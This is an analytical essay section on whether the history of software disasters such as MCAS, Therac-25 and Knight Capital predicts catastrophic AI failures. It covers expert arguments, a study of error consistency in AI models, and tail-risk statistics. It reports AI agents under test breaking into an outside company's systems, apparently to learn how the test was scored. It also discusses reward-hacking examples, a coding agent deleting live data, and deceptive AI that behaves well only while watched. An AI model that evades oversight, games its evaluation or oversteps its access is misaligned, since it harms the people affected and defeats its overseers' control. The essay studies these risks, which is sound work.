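Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks the difference lies mainly in the consequences. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) write that when today's specialised AI fails, somebody loses money, privacy or perhaps a life, and people can do better next time. If a superintelligence's safety mechanism failed, everyone might lose everything, so developers couldn't release an almost-finished version to volunteers and wait for bug reports, as software companies do.

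However, Yampolskiy told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that controlling a superintelligence would require a safety system that never made a mistake, and that he didn't think this was "a property of complex software systems". So he treats past software failures as good evidence that AI will fail, but not as evidence of how bad the failure will be. That position is easier to defend than the view that the record is worthless.

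The weakest part of his argument is the claim that failure would be all or nothing. That may be true of a system far more capable than everyone trying to stop it, but a less capable one could try to escape and be caught, giving people plenty to study.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on learning from accidents

Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky accept that weaker AI systems may cause visible disasters first, but they doubt that people would learn much about superintelligence from those disasters. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an AI able to kill everybody "is not the sort of AI that makes clumsy mistakes". They add that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet.

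Yudkowsky and Soares also think AI developers are bad at learning from their accidents. In 1967 a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a rehearsal on the ground. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaky cooling line, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. Nobody designs the inner workings of an AI model, which come out of training. When a model misbehaves, its developers usually can't find the faulty part, so they train it further until the bad behaviour is rare. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chatbots that were still flattering their users in August 2025, months after well-publicised cases of flattery had ended in psychosis and suicide.

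This objection applies to honest errors too, and it weakens the locality argument's premise that each correction makes the next error rarer. Hardware limits like those added to the Therac-25 can reduce the harm from undiscovered faults, but only because the software isn't searching for a way around them. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would search for one.

Their argument is strongest for a system that can already outwit everybody, and it's much less clear that AI must become such a system. A reader who reviewed Soares's essay for a collection of the year's best listed three ways out:

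- An AI might pursue a long-term goal and also want to act with integrity, as many people do, and the second want might win when they conflict.
- Developers might build the goal in such a way that betraying people never looks like a good means to it.
- Developers might decline to build AI that pursues long-term goals on its own.

The reviewer thought all three would be difficult. The last would also mean giving up much of what AI companies are trying to sell.

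### The case for a continuum

Power Peg, the old code on Knight's servers, kept sending orders because it could not detect that it had already reached its target total. MCAS, on the 737 MAX, kept correcting a tilt that didn't exist, and activated again after a pilot had reversed its correction. Both were loops that acted on false information to reach a target.

By Soares's test, MCAS slightly "wanted" the nose down, because it produced that outcome despite one obstacle, the pilot's thumb switch. But it had only one method, and could do nothing else once the pilots on the first Lion Air flight had cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. A chess program has many more methods, since it can reach checkmate against almost any defence, but it can act only on the board. An AI agent with a web browser and a company's passwords has even more. Soares says chess programs show some want-like behaviour,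 and he calls the gap between them and more capable systems "quantitative".

Other writers also place old software and AI on the same spectrum. Scott and Yampolskiy included plain software failures in their survey of AI failures because these were "close enough to AI on the software spectrum" to be instructive. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker note that, on the most extreme view, any program with an "if" statement is a simple AI and all its bugs are AI failures. These are choices about which examples to collect, so they don't show that large failures will resemble small ones.

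Small goal-directed failures already exist, and they are better evidence for a continuum. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker list a program that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a target but rode in circles around it, one that paused a game to avoid losing, and one that touched a football repeatedly to get credit for possession. Nobody was hurt, because the programs could affect only a game or a simulation. Like many bugs, these failures seem to have stayed small because people had delegated little to the software.

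*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reaches a similar position from an engineering perspective. Planning, learning from feedback and copying software all have long histories, but one general-purpose model can now combine them with tools, a memory and permission to keep running. Permissions still matter, because a system that can only read a database can't change the records directly, though it may influence somebody who can.

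Knight Capital's trading software was meant to fill customers' orders, and Boeing's MCAS was meant to keep an aircraft's nose from rising too far. People had chosen both objectives, and the software failed because its information was wrong. A working angle-of-attack sensor would have saved both of the 737 MAX aircraft that crashed. In a goal-directed AI failure, the objective itself is wrong, so better information would make the system more dangerous. It might, for example, use accurate information about its overseers to get past them.

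The record of past software and automation disasters isn't necessarily a good guide to goal-directed AI failures, even though, as the continuum argument shows, no sharp line separates such failures from bugs. Candles and forest fires burn by the same chemistry, but watching a million candles would teach someone very little about how forests burn.

### How AI models fail in experiments

Whether AI failures will look more like accidents or like the pursuit of a wrong goal is partly an empirical question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues tried to answer it in *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026) by measuring how consistent AI models are when they go wrong. Several of them worked at Anthropic or held its research fellowships.

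They split each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose a woman weighs 70 kilograms. One bathroom scale always shows 73, so its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its average squared error is 9. Another shows 67 half the time and 73 the other half, so its bias is 0, but its variance and average squared error are both 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second. An AI that steadily pursued the wrong goal should resemble the first scale.

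The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba. In most tests, Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge
- repairs to real software projects, which automatic tests then checked
- questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to disconnection
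- a mathematical exercise, in which small models that the team had trained imitated a procedure for finding the lowest point of a curve, step by step.

The clearest result was that, on every task, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which alone could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were about as accurate as the short ones but much less consistent with one another.

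The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. In the mathematical exercise, bias fell faster than variance as models got larger, which may mean that they learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

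Averaging several answers helped, because it reduces variance without changing bias. If bias² is 1 and variance is 9, averaging nine independent answers cuts the variance to 1 and the total error from 10 to 2. But averaging works poorly for an agent acting in the world, because actions such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and that it is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. But they believe their own tasks had well-chosen objectives, and they make an exception for very capable models trained on badly chosen ones. The bias this causes could come to dominate as the other errors shrink.

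### What the critics said

The paper annoyed many people who worry about goal-directed AI. The longest criticism, posted on an online forum soon afterwards, made three main points.

The critic thought the name "incoherence" was misleading. A model that made almost no errors could still score as highly incoherent if its few errors happened to vary, even though it might be extremely good at pursuing a goal. A broken program that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

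The critic also accused the paper of selective emphasis, because consistency had stayed the same or improved in most of its experiments on model size. The critic did not make this complaint about the finding on longer reasoning.

The last point was that an AI that was deliberately deceiving its developers could behave well while they measured it, whatever its score.

A co-author replied that the measure describes what failures look like, however rare they are. If a model's mistakes vary, a wrong goal that appears in one run is unlikely to appear in the next, so copies of the model are less likely to work towards it together. He also argued that a deceptive AI fits the framework because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted, which would count as bias. This reasonably explains how to classify such an AI but not how to detect one, because the bias would appear only when the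 AI stopped behaving well. The team conceded that parts of its blog post were sloppy and overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. It revised the post, and the paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

Another problem with applying these results here is that the split between bias and variance does not match the split between bugs and goal-directed failures. Many of the worst bugs on record were almost pure bias. Robodebt's averaging produced the same wrong debt every time for the same income, and MCAS pushed the nose down whenever the faulty sensor triggered it.

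| | The same failure each time | A different failure each time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Robodebt, MCAS | the Therac-25's race condition |
| Goal-directed failure | an AI that always pursues the same wrong objective | an AI whose objective changes from run to run |

Even if the forecast of industrial accidents is correct, the accidents could still be large. Inconsistent errors are less likely to affect many copies of a model at once, but that doesn't help where a single wrong action could do enormous harm.

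Hägele and colleagues also tested none of the leading models of autumn 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which can work on much longer tasks. If failures continued to become less consistent as tasks got longer, these models would fail even less consistently on such tasks. But developers have also worked hard to keep agents focused on their goals, and nobody has published the same measurements for these models.

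### An incident in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents under test broke into an outside company's systems. This is hard to classify as a bug, because the agents got past protections meant to keep intruders out, which none of the software in the seven cases did. An agent could still do this by mistake, for example if it thought the company's computers were part of the test. But METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, reported in August that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored. If that is correct, the agents were pursuing an objective their makers hadn't intended, so the incident was a goal-directed failure.

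Yampolskiy would probably agree. According to The Great Simplification's *Ep 233*, he sees a recent "multi-agent jailbreak of frontier models", which may be the same event, as early evidence that AI systems can evade oversight and coordinate without people knowing.

The incident is evidence that goal-directed failures are not purely hypothetical. It also suggests that they can come from systems short of superintelligence and leave evidence behind, since people discovered this one and investigated it. The record of such failures is only beginning and is much shorter than the record of software bugs, but it is more relevant to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

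### Features that would make the record irrelevant

None of the three behaviours in the table near the start of this section is enough on its own to distinguish a goal-directed failure from an ordinary bug. Ordinary bugs can take up resources. A faulty program can gradually fill a computer's memory, and Knight's router built up billions of dollars of positions. Bugs can also stay hidden for years, like the one at Moody's that managers concealed. The difference is whether the system responds to a safeguard by changing its behaviour in a way that defeats it. The Therac-25 did not do this, since it would have fired the same beam whether or not an inspector was in the room.

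Developers can test for this feature by blocking one route to a result and seeing whether the system finds another, or by checking whether it behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching. Finding the feature would be very informative, but failing to find it is only weak evidence of its absence if the system is clever enough to recognise the test.

The system would need two more features before the history of what stopped past errors became irrelevant. It would have to keep the same objective, despite interruptions and across its copies, for long enough to carry out a plan. The results of Hägele and colleagues offer some reassurance on this point, if they hold for newer models. The system would also have to be capable enough to succeed against people who were trying to stop it. A system that tried to get round its safeguards and usually failed would be alarming, but people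 could catch it and learn from the attempt, much as they do with human criminals.

If a system had all three features, a cut-off or an alert operator would no longer be a reason to expect small damage. Only limits the system couldn't change, such as having no connection to a dangerous machine, would still work as they did in the past.

How people responded to past software failures would still be relevant even if goal-directed AI failures differ in kind from bugs. The makers of the Therac-25 denied its faults for months, and the Post Office defended Horizon for about 20 years, although neither system did anything to deceive the people in charge of it. An AI system that gave them plausible reasons to trust it would probably have kept their trust for longer.

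## How far the record can be extrapolated

No honest error in software, as opposed to a goal-directed failure, is known to have killed a million people. This is only limited evidence about how bad future AI errors could get, because the known errors are probably not a fair sample of a very large number of errors, and future systems will probably have more authority than past ones.

### How errors get into the record

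The seven cases are famous partly because they are good for teaching. The Therac-25 has identifiable faults, known victims and a thorough investigation, and by 1993 Leveson and Turner already described its accidents as among the "most widely cited" of their kind. Peter Neumann, an American computer scientist, spent decades collecting computer failures in a list titled *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* (Neumann, 2002). Its cases are illustrative, as the title indicates, so they are very useful for learning how software fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

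The published cases also make a typical software failure look much more harmful than it is. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on workplace safety, most computer failures injure nobody, and they become public only when they are of general interest.

Dispersed harm is easier to miss. The trade magazine Baseline's table of deaths from software-related accidents lists three for the 2003 blackout. Anderson and Bell later estimated about 90 deaths in New York City alone. They found those deaths only by comparing the death rate with its normal level, which nobody does for most software failures.

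No historical record could include an error that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it. If software errors wiped out the people on half of 1,000 planets like ours, historians on the other 500 would still find no such extinction in their records, just as ours do. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weaker evidence against this risk than it seems. This doesn't apply to smaller catastrophes, because an error that killed a million people would leave billions to record it.

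### Counting the deaths

In 1994, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie tried to count computer-related deaths worldwide. He first had to decide what counted as an accident, a computer and a connection between the two. Using Neumann's reports and other sources, he counted about 1,100 deaths up to the end of 1992. He attributed only about 3 percent to software errors and 4 percent to physical faults, such as failed components. Nearly all the rest came from how people and computers interacted, for example when a crew misunderstood what an automatic system was doing.

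According to yabrielus's summary, *MacKenzie (1994), “Computer-related accidental death”* (2018), MacKenzie considered his data inadequate and concluded that design faults alone rarely kill anyone. Counting only deaths caused by bugs would therefore leave out most of the deaths in which computers played a part.

Twenty years later, *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News* (Ko, Dosono and Duriseti, 2014) used newspapers and magazines instead. The researchers searched three archives for English-language articles containing "glitch", the only one of eight words they tried that usually referred to software. ("Bug" often meant an insect.) They found 386,381 articles published between January 1980 and July 2012, which a program grouped into 58,577 stories. They read and classified 6,705 of the stories, of which 3,977 were about software.

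Only 47 stories reported deaths, with a total of at least 1,691. Each of these stories reported between 1 and 270 deaths, with a median of 8. Extrapolating to all the stories, Ko and colleagues estimated about 15,000 reported deaths over 32 years that somebody had blamed at least partly on software.

This estimate could easily be too high or too low. The researchers included every story with six or more articles but only some of the others, so if deaths attract coverage, the sample contained too many of them. But the search may have missed a fatal overdose if journalists didn't call it a "glitch", and it missed anything reported only in other languages.

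The worst case also depends on what "related" means. Baseline includes an American Airlines crash in Colombia in 1995 that killed 159 people. A jury later held the maker of the flight-management system 17 percent responsible. One could count all 159 deaths, 17 percent of them (27), or none.

Lists of AI failures have similar problems. Scott and Yampolskiy chose their examples by hand, took nearly all of them from 2016 to 2019, and acknowledged that their judgements about preventability and intent were partly subjective. An earlier timeline by Yampolskiy showed failures growing exponentially in number and severity, but people were also using AI much more and paying more attention to its failures. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of submitted reports, relies mainly on the press and so tends to miss failures that the press misses. None of these lists records how many times people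 used AI without incident.

### A thousand incidents without a catastrophe

Suppose, generously, that the record is a fair sample of 1,000 independent incidents, none of them catastrophic. The rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb for trials without failures, then gives an upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per incident.

If each incident has a chance p of becoming a catastrophe, the chance that n incidents all stay limited is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately

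p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With n at 1,000, p is 0.3 percent. One can therefore be about 95 percent confident that fewer than three incidents in 1,000 would become catastrophes.

A record of 1,000 incidents without a catastrophe can't exclude a 0.3 percent chance of catastrophe in each incident. If AI led to 100 times as many incidents, a chance that high would mean about 300 catastrophes among 100,000 incidents, though the true number might be zero.

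A longer record doesn't help if future incidents always outnumber past ones 100 to 1. After 10,000 incidents without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the catastrophe rate falls to 0.03 percent, but there would then be a million incidents to come, and 0.03 percent of a million is again 300. To limit the expected number of catastrophes to one, the clean record would have to contain three times as many incidents as the future it is meant to cover.

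The calculation also assumes that every incident could have become a catastrophe. If only ten of the 1,000 happened in systems able to kill a million people, the other 990 are irrelevant, as the limited-delegation argument says. Ten clean trials are compatible with a chance of up to about 26 percent each. (For such small numbers the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is more accurate than 3/n.)

Incidents that share a cause are not independent. Robodebt sent out hundreds of thousands of false demands, but they all came from one method of calculation, so they are closer to one observation than to hundreds of thousands. Widespread use of the same few AI models would make this problem worse.

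### How quickly the worst case grows

The rule of three ignores how large each incident was, so an error that killed 346 people counts the same as one that killed nobody. Another method uses the sizes. In many heavy-tailed distributions, the chance that an event is larger than x falls in proportion to x⁻ᵃ, at least for large events. A smaller a means a heavier tail. Raising x tenfold makes events larger than x a tenth as common if a is 1, and a hundredth as common if a is 2.

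If the share of events larger than x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ, the largest of n events typically grows in proportion to n^(1/a), because it is about the size that one event in n exceeds. With 100 times as many events, the largest would typically be about 100 times as large if a is 1, but ten times as large if a is 2.

The table starts from the two 737 MAX crashes, with 346 deaths, and multiplies the number of events by 100.

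| a | Typical worst case | Chance that at least one event kills a million people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 3,500 deaths | 1 in 80,000 |
| 1 | about 35,000 deaths | 3 percent |
| 0.7 | about 250,000 deaths | 31 percent |
| 0.5 | about 3.5 million deaths | 84 percent |

The last column is necessary because the worst event can be much larger than is typical. When a is 1, events that kill at least a million people are about 2,900 times as rare as events that kill at least 346. If the past record would typically contain one event of at least 346 deaths, a record 100 times as long would typically contain 100, and the expected number of events with at least a million deaths would be 100 divided by 2,900, or about 0.03.

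The forecast thus depends almost entirely on a, and the data on software failures allow only a rough estimate of it. Of the news stories that Ko and colleagues collected, 44 gave a number of deaths, with a median of 8 and a maximum of 270. The maximum is 34 times the median, and events with at least 270 deaths were about 22 times as rare as those with at least 8, which implies that a is about 0.9. For money, 28 stories gave a loss, with a median of $7.7 million and a maximum of $7 billion. The same calculation gives an a of about 0.4.

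These estimates are crude because each uses only two points on the distribution. The estimate for deaths is also unsafe to extrapolate very far, because plane crashes accounted for most of the tolls above 50, and the number of people a plane can carry limits how many a crash can kill. A distribution can look heavy-tailed up to a few hundred deaths and then stop abruptly at a physical limit like this.

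Researchers have measured tails more carefully elsewhere in computing. In 2010, Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette found that the tail exponent a was about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data were lost in a single breach. Many of those breaches were thefts, so the figure reflects the size of databases as much as the size of errors. In 2011, Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27 percent, but the worst sixth of projects averaged about 200 percent. Their study shows how badly an average can describe the projects that go most wrong, but it doesn't give a value for a.

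If a is 1 or less, the average has no stable value. It keeps rising as the record gets longer, because an occasional event is large enough to pull it up. The 2008 crisis does this to the average financial loss, if it is included.

### When the systems change too

Both methods assume that new incidents will differ from old ones only in number. In *Safety Critical Systems*, John Knight, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, predicted that future systems whose failure could kill people or do great damage would be "more common and more powerful". The methods can allow for more systems by increasing n, but if those systems are also more powerful, past incidents come from a different distribution from future ones.

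If each system could reach ten times as many people and the damage from its errors rose in proportion, the typical worst case would rise from 35,000 deaths to 350,000, with a at 1 and 100 times as many incidents. With 100 times the reach, it would be 3.5 million, which is catastrophic on the scale used here. Damage is rate multiplied by time, up to a limit set by exposure, and the forecast covers systems with different limits from those in the record.

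Damage might rise more slowly than a system's authority, as Williams and Yampolskiy expect, and better safeguards might cancel out the increase, as they have in much of aviation. But those expectations come from knowing how the systems work, not from counting past accidents.

People's beliefs about safety can also change the outcome. MacKenzie discussed the "Titanic effect", in which accidents are more catastrophic the safer people believe a system to be. If hospitals drop their backup procedures because of a clean record, the next failure will do more harm than the record suggested. In yabrielus's summary, MacKenzie adds that people can also make computers safer by believing they are dangerous. A frightening forecast can therefore overstate the harm, because it leads people to take precautions.

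### What experts expect

Where data are lacking, one can ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to estimate how much harm each of 24 risks would do by late 2030. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own, a procedure called the Delphi method.

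The survey separated AI "pursuing its own goals" from a "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail to work reliably. It counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. An outcome could therefore count as catastrophic without killing anyone. The losses on CDOs by 2009, for example, would have been five times the financial threshold.

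On average, the experts gave AI pursuing its own goals about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were, and 9 percent if they took practical and affordable precautions. Without new precautions, they gave 12.8 percent to false or misleading information that AI spreads inadvertently, which is mostly a kind of honest error. All 24 risks, including a lack of capability or robustness, got more than 5 percent even with precautions. These experts were therefore much more worried about honest errors than Shah and colleagues, who think mistakes are unlikely to cause severe harm.

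There is some reason to doubt these numbers. If 24 independent risks each had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks like this, because the outcomes are probably linked and the researchers didn't ask experts about the total. Still, every risk on the list was put at 5 percent or more, which suggests that some experts avoided very low numbers or that a few gave very high ones. If nine experts say 1 percent and one says 60 percent, the average is almost 7 percent.

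The panel may also have been more worried than most experts. Some members volunteered, and they rated only the risks they said they knew about. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, but for a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

The experts also did not always draw the line between malfunction and goals in the same place. One cited a coding agent that deletes a company's live data as an example of AI pursuing its own goal, because the deletion was a step in the agent's plan. Under the definition used here, the deletion would be an honest error if the agent was only trying to do the job and misjudged what the command would do.

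The survey's comments on unreliable AI are more informative than its percentages. One expert thought unreliable AI could cause a catastrophe if a country's critical infrastructure or defences relied on fragile AI components and had no backup. With testing, fail-safe design and human oversight, the same expert expected most of the harm to be minor or "substantial", which the survey defined as up to 99 casualties. On this view, the size of the worst error depends more on what people connect AI to than on how often it fails.
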